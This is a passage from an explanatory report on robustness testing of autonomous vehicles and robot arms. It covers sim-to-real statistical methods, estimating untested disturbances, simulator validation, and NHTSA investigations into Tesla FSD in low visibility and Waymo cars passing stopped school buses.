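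Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those 60 differences. The better the simulator predicts which deliveries will fail, the less the differences vary and the more precise the estimate is. With a poor simulator, the differences can vary more than the real results do, and then the simulation doesn't help. In the researchers' tests of robots that pick up objects, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, by more than 20% when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was close to zero.

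Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adjust the weight of the simulation to its quality. With n real runs, k additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × the variance of a single real result

With ten times as many simulated runs as real ones, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the variance by 74%, but a correlation of 0.3 lowers it by only 8%. In theory, the estimate is never less precise than one from real runs alone, but the team has to estimate the correlation from a small sample. When Badithela and colleagues tested a method of this kind, its intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulated runs.

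*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulation with sequential testing. Before each real trial, the method uses several simulators to bet on the outcome, and it adjusts the weight given to each simulator as results come in. Chen and Weng prove that the resulting interval is valid no matter when the team stops testing or which simulators it uses.

The reported savings have different baselines:

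| Method | Saving in trials | Compared with | Assumptions besides independent trials under constant conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues (2025) | Up to 32% | Earlier sequential tests | Only success or failure counts; maximum number of trials fixed in advance |
| Snyder and colleagues (2026) | About 70% in simulation, 45% on real robots | Fixed batches of 200 simulated or 50 real trials per task and system | Scores have a known minimum and maximum |
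| Badithela and colleagues (2026) | Up to 50% | Sequential tests with a Bonferroni correction | Division of the permitted error fixed in advance |
| Badithela and colleagues (2025) | 20% to 25% | Real trials alone | Paired scenarios chosen at random; scores have a known minimum and maximum |

The savings of 70% and 45% depend on the batch sizes. Snyder and colleagues describe the batch of 50 as arbitrary, and a smaller batch would have made the saving look smaller.

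For a red team, the correlation between simulated and real results is the most doubtful part. A simulator that predicts the van's failures well in clear weather may predict them badly in fog, so the team needs new paired trials for each perturbation. It can't know how many real runs the simulator will save until it has done some of these trials.

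## From the test suite to deployment

Even if a red team could measure the van's loss exactly under every perturbation in its suite, it wouldn't know how much performance the van will lose in service. The suite includes only perturbations that somebody chose, and the van will face others in the city, such as fog thicker than any the team simulated, smoke from a kitchen fire, or a dead camera on a day with low sun.

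### The part of the loss that nobody tested

The team can write the expected loss in deployment as

L = Σ wₖLₖ + u × Lᵤ

Lₖ is the measured loss under tested kind k, and wₖ is that kind's share of disturbed driving. In the last term, u is the total share of untested kinds, and Lᵤ is the average loss under them. The shares add up to 1. A severity or combination that the team never ran counts as an untested kind. The exposure-weighted loss in the example report was the same sum with u set to zero.

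The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next disturbance will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose the operator draws 200 disturbances independently and at random from the fleet's driving, sorts them by kind, and finds that 14 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance is then 14/200, or 7%, because 14 of the 200 disturbances would have been of a new kind if drawn after the other 199, and the remaining 186 would not.

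The team now tests every kind in the pile and finds an average loss of 4%, weighted by exposure. Known kinds therefore contribute 0.93 × 4%, or about 3.7%, to the total loss. The total could range from about 3.7%, if the unseen kinds do no harm, to about 10.7%, if the van fails every task under them. The tests neither support nor refute a claim that the loss is below 5%. That claim holds only if the loss under unseen kinds averages less than about 18%, which nobody can measure directly.

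The 7% estimate is also rough. If ten other kinds had appeared exactly twice, a standard formula would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. The estimate also depends on how well the sample represents the conditions the van will face. Two hundred disturbances from one stormy week provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones, and a summer's driving includes no ice. If the log contains only moments when the van braked hard or called for help, it leaves out disturbances the van failed to detect, which may be the worst ones.

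The value of u also depends on what counts as a kind. It will be close to zero if "bad weather" is a single kind, and close to 100% if every pattern of raindrops is its own kind. The team should list the kinds before sorting, and make them narrow enough that the van's loss is roughly constant within each. Like exposure weights, the estimate doesn't work for attacks.

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with the same gap. It covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as low sun hiding a cyclist from a camera that is working as designed. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A Good-Turing estimate could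 support part of that argument, but it includes unseen kinds of scenario whether or not they are dangerous, so the 7% might be mostly odd shadows or might include a flooded underpass.

### Does robustness carry over?

Developers often hope that a system trained to withstand synthetic disturbances will also cope better with real ones that nobody simulated. If it did, Lᵤ would fall along with the measured losses.

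The early evidence, from image classification, was discouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared about 200 classifiers on synthetic changes, such as noise and simulated weather, and on natural ones, such as photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so raw accuracy can make a network look robust when it is merely good. The study therefore used a measure called effective robustness:

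effective robustness = A(shifted) − β(A(clean))

A is accuracy, and β is the accuracy we'd expect on the shifted images, given the clean accuracy and the trend across ordinary classifiers. Suppose detectors that find 90% of pedestrians in clear air typically find 72% in real fog. A new detector that finds 90% in clear air and 73% in fog has an effective robustness of 1 point. It may beat an older model by 13 points in fog, but nearly all of that gain comes from being a better detector in all conditions.

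By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes often carried over to natural ones barely or not at all. Training on larger and more varied image datasets helped in several cases, but most techniques designed to improve robustness did not.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offered part of the explanation in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They measured the similarity between training and test distortions, and found that training helped more when the two were alike. Networks trained with several recent methods did much worse on new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found a similar pattern for attacks, where training a network to resist small pixel changes gave limited protection against other types, such as attacks that warp the image.

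These classifiers are old and only labelled photographs. There is less evidence on current driving and robot models, but it is somewhat more hopeful. The camera network that Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained on synthetic perturbations in 2026 also coped with real mud, raindrops and low sun, which is more transfer than one would expect from the 2020 results. However, mud and raindrops resemble some of the filters used in its training, so this doesn't contradict Mintun and colleagues' findings.

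An experiment with a robot arm leaves the same doubt. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained the arm to grasp objects on a pink table in fixed lighting. They then collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of three difficult conditions: blue light, a blue table, and a table of a different height. After further training, the arm succeeded two to seven times as often as before in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no demonstrations.

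That transfer is useful, but red light is similar to blue light. The researchers tested the retrained arm only in normal conditions, in the three new conditions, and with the other colours, so we don't know whether the extra data also helped when, for example, a laptop partly hid the object.

### Passing the suite without becoming robust

A developer can overfit to a suite without cheating. If every release is tested on the same 40 perturbations, engineers will train on them, tune the tracker until the scores improve, and ship whichever candidate did best. Each step is sensible, but over time the score becomes a poorer guide to how the system performs under any other disturbance.

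Withheld perturbations reveal this, provided that the red team withholds whole families. Suppose it gives the developers half of its families and keeps the rest secret, along with some unusual settings of the families it gave away. These are invented losses before and after the developers retrain the van:

| Perturbations | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Those the developers trained on | 12% | 3% |
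| Withheld settings of the same families, such as larger raindrops | 12% | 5% |
| Withheld families, such as mud and condensation | 12% | 11% |

The third row shows that retraining hardly improved the van's handling of disturbances it hasn't met. In the first row, retraining removed three-quarters of the performance loss, and the second row seems to confirm that it worked, so a team that had withheld only new severities would have reported a success.

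The third row also gives the best available guess at Lᵤ, 11%. If 7% of disturbances are unseen and the average loss under known kinds is 4%, the total loss would be about 4.5%, just inside the 5% limit. A buyer should be wary of approving the van on that basis, because somebody on the team thought of mud and condensation, and disturbances that nobody thought of may well be worse.

Withholding a family tests very little if it is nearly the same as one the developers already have, as two formulas for camera noise can be. A similarity measure like the one Mintun and colleagues used could help the team check for this. A withheld family also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn something from each score the red team reports on it, even if they never see an image. The team can slow this down by reporting only whether the van passed and by replacing a family after a few releases.

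### When to believe a simulator

Most of these losses will come from a simulator, and a simulator can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the team runs the van in simulation and on a test track, with these invented success rates:

| | Simulator | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 92% | 90% |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | 86% | 70% |
| Loss | 6 points | 20 points |

The simulator is accurate to within 2 points in clear air but misses most of the performance loss that a red team needs to measure. Checking it only in clear air would not reveal this error, so the team needs paired trials for each perturbation, preferably at more than one severity.

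Matching failure rates aren't enough if the team wants to use the simulator to find and repair faults. Suppose the team runs 60 foggy scenarios in simulation and on the track, and the van fails 15 in each. If they are mostly the same 15, the developers can study the failures in simulation. If only five scenarios appear on both lists, that is barely more than the four or so expected by chance. The simulator then gives roughly the right failure rate for the wrong reasons, and a repair that works in simulation may do nothing on the road.

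Road tests should include scenarios that the van passed in simulation, or the team can't learn how many real failures the simulator missed. Goel and colleagues couldn't learn this from their tests with 3D-printed plugs, because they didn't print shapes that had seemed harmless.

When the simulated and real results disagree, the team can compare them one stage at a time. It replays the same scene and checks whether the simulated scanner loses the same points as the real one, then whether the detector misses the same objects, and then whether the van takes the same distance to stop. The team should repeat the comparison after changing the camera or scanner, because the earlier validation covered only the old hardware.

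### Forecasting failure from edited photographs

Building an accurate simulator for a robot arm that works from camera images can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming*, by Majumdar and colleagues, describes RoboART, a program meant to work without one. RoboART needs some ordinary pictures from the robot's cameras, the robot's usual success rate, and access to the internal signals of the robot's network.

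In the first of two steps, an image generator edits pictures from the start of ordinary attempts, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects all four.

Then the program runs the edited pictures through the robot's own network and measures how far the internal signals are from those for familiar pictures. It uses unedited pictures to set a threshold. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the distance that about 35% of those pictures exceed. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited pictures below the threshold. If 60 of 100 pictures edited to show blue light exceed it, the predicted success rate in blue light is 40%.

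This assumes, as the researchers state openly, that a robot fails about as often as its network registers its surroundings as unusual. That isn't guaranteed. A network could respond strongly to a red tablecloth while the robot still grasps perfectly well, and the 35% of ordinary pictures above the threshold may not be the ones in which the robot fails.

To test the predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, with two differently built control networks and twelve changes to the scene. The changes were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. Both networks succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions.

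| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted and measured success | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured results | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The program correctly predicted that changing the table height would greatly reduce the first network's performance, and that a person nearby would have much less effect. In the real world, a change of a few centimetres in height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. Many engineers would probably have guessed the reverse, since the training data contained objects in many positions on the table.

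The researchers describe both gaps as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That seems right for the first network but too generous for the second. With 20 real trials and 100 edited pictures, a perfect method would be off by at most about 10 points on average, so the second network's 19-point gap includes a good deal of real error. A red team couldn't use such forecasts to check a 5% limit, but it could use them to decide which conditions to test on the robot first, as long as it also tests some that the program rated harmless.

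When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited pictures with real photographs from the altered scenes, the predictions did not improve, and the gaps were 20 and 21 points. The smaller number of photographs, about 20 per condition, explains part of this. The rest suggests that the least reliable step is inferring "will fail" from "strange", and perhaps that the 10-point result was slightly lucky.

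The edits have their own faults. Changing the colour of the light doesn't change the shadows, and the added object may have incompatible shapes in the overhead and wrist camera pictures. The method also can't detect changes that don't show in a picture, such as a heavier bottle. Because it uses only the first picture of each attempt, it misses errors that build up as the arm moves.

A learned world model is meant to cover that last part. It is a network, usually a video generator, that predicts the next camera images from the robot's commands, so the robot can act in closed loop inside generated video. The planner with the speed bias, discussed earlier, went through closed-loop tests of this kind. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such a system for robot arms. The team edited scenes to add unfamiliar objects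 and backgrounds, ran eight versions of its control network in the generated video, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The system predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change would reduce performance most.

A world model can rank losses more easily than it can measure them, though. If it halved every loss, the order would still be right, but a van with a 9% loss would pass a 5% limit. A video generator trained mostly on successful attempts may also show the gripper closing neatly on an object that a real gripper would have knocked over. As with any simulator, paired trials for each kind of disturbance would reveal such errors.

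### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Failures in service are the hardest check on any test programme. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has investigated two cases that show what testers can learn from such failures.

The first concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a camera-only driver assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

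A developer can't train a system for every kind of dust cloud, but if such a monitor detects trouble and the system hands over control in time, Lᵤ, the untested term in the sum, can stay small, at least for safety. This only works if the monitor recognises conditions that the developer didn't think of, so a red team needs to test that separately.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 and has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also showed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

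Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. The sample is small, but after any repair a red team should likewise ask how many of the other known failures the repair would have changed.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A Good-Turing estimate from such records would have the problem described above, because the sample leaves out events that nobody recognised.

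On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many cover what a red team would report. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how severe each condition is, if Tesla knows. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility and alert the driver, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

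NHTSA also asked for any validation Tesla did in reduced visibility before or after it dropped radar. Until the answers are public, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's tests omitted these conditions or included them and gave reassuring results. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. No later step appears to be public as of October 2026.

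### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had an older feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on.

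The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so the fault appeared only when the new prediction method was combined with the old rule. A team that tested the new predictions against recorded traffic could have found them more accurate than the old ones and still missed the fault. This is one reason to repeat the whole suite in closed loop after each change to a module. But the recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so we can't tell whether they included stopped school buses.

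Ordinary driving would have revealed the fault slowly. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to it, from 25 September to 14 November. In October, NHTSA said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, it drove roughly 18 million miles between the broad release in mid-September and the end of the repair in mid-November, which works out to one citation every 1.5 million miles. A test drive of a million similar miles would have had only about an even chance of producing one. There were presumably more incidents than citations, but simulating a street with a stopped bus would still reveal the fault much faster.

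Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", but the recall report gives no details of the validation. In December, Waymo decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions related to the fault. Waymo said it believed the repaired cars handled these situations better than human drivers, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November after the update.

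More failures to stop for school buses followed, and in January 2026, Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, put the district's total at about two dozen. They also reported that Waymo had met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Recordings of those patterns and conditions could give a test suite school bus cases that its developers had not imagined.

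At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary finding that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. No software test would have caught the assistant's mistake. If a van can get help from a person, that person is part of the system under test, and the red team should measure how often people answer wrongly when the video is blurred or they have ten seconds to decide.

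NHTSA has since opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB investigation was still open in September.

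Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. If there were 12 incidents in the 8 weeks before a repair and 20 in the 20 weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by a third. School buses also mostly stop running in the summer, so the cars had few opportunities to commit a violation in some of the months without citations. Both sides need the number of times a car encountered a stopped school bus in each period. With 300 independent encounters and no violations, for example, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than 1% of stopped school buses.

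Two further Waymo recalls in 2026 involved other hazards. According to NHTSA, the software might let a car on a faster road slow down and then drive into standing water. According to NHTSA's notice of the second recall, it might also let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Before it had a permanent repair, Waymo tightened weather limits for the first hazard and reduced freeway driving for the second. Such restrictions lower the exposure w in the deployment sum but don't change the loss. An operator can impose them within days of learning about a hazard, whereas new software takes longer to write and has to go through the suite again.
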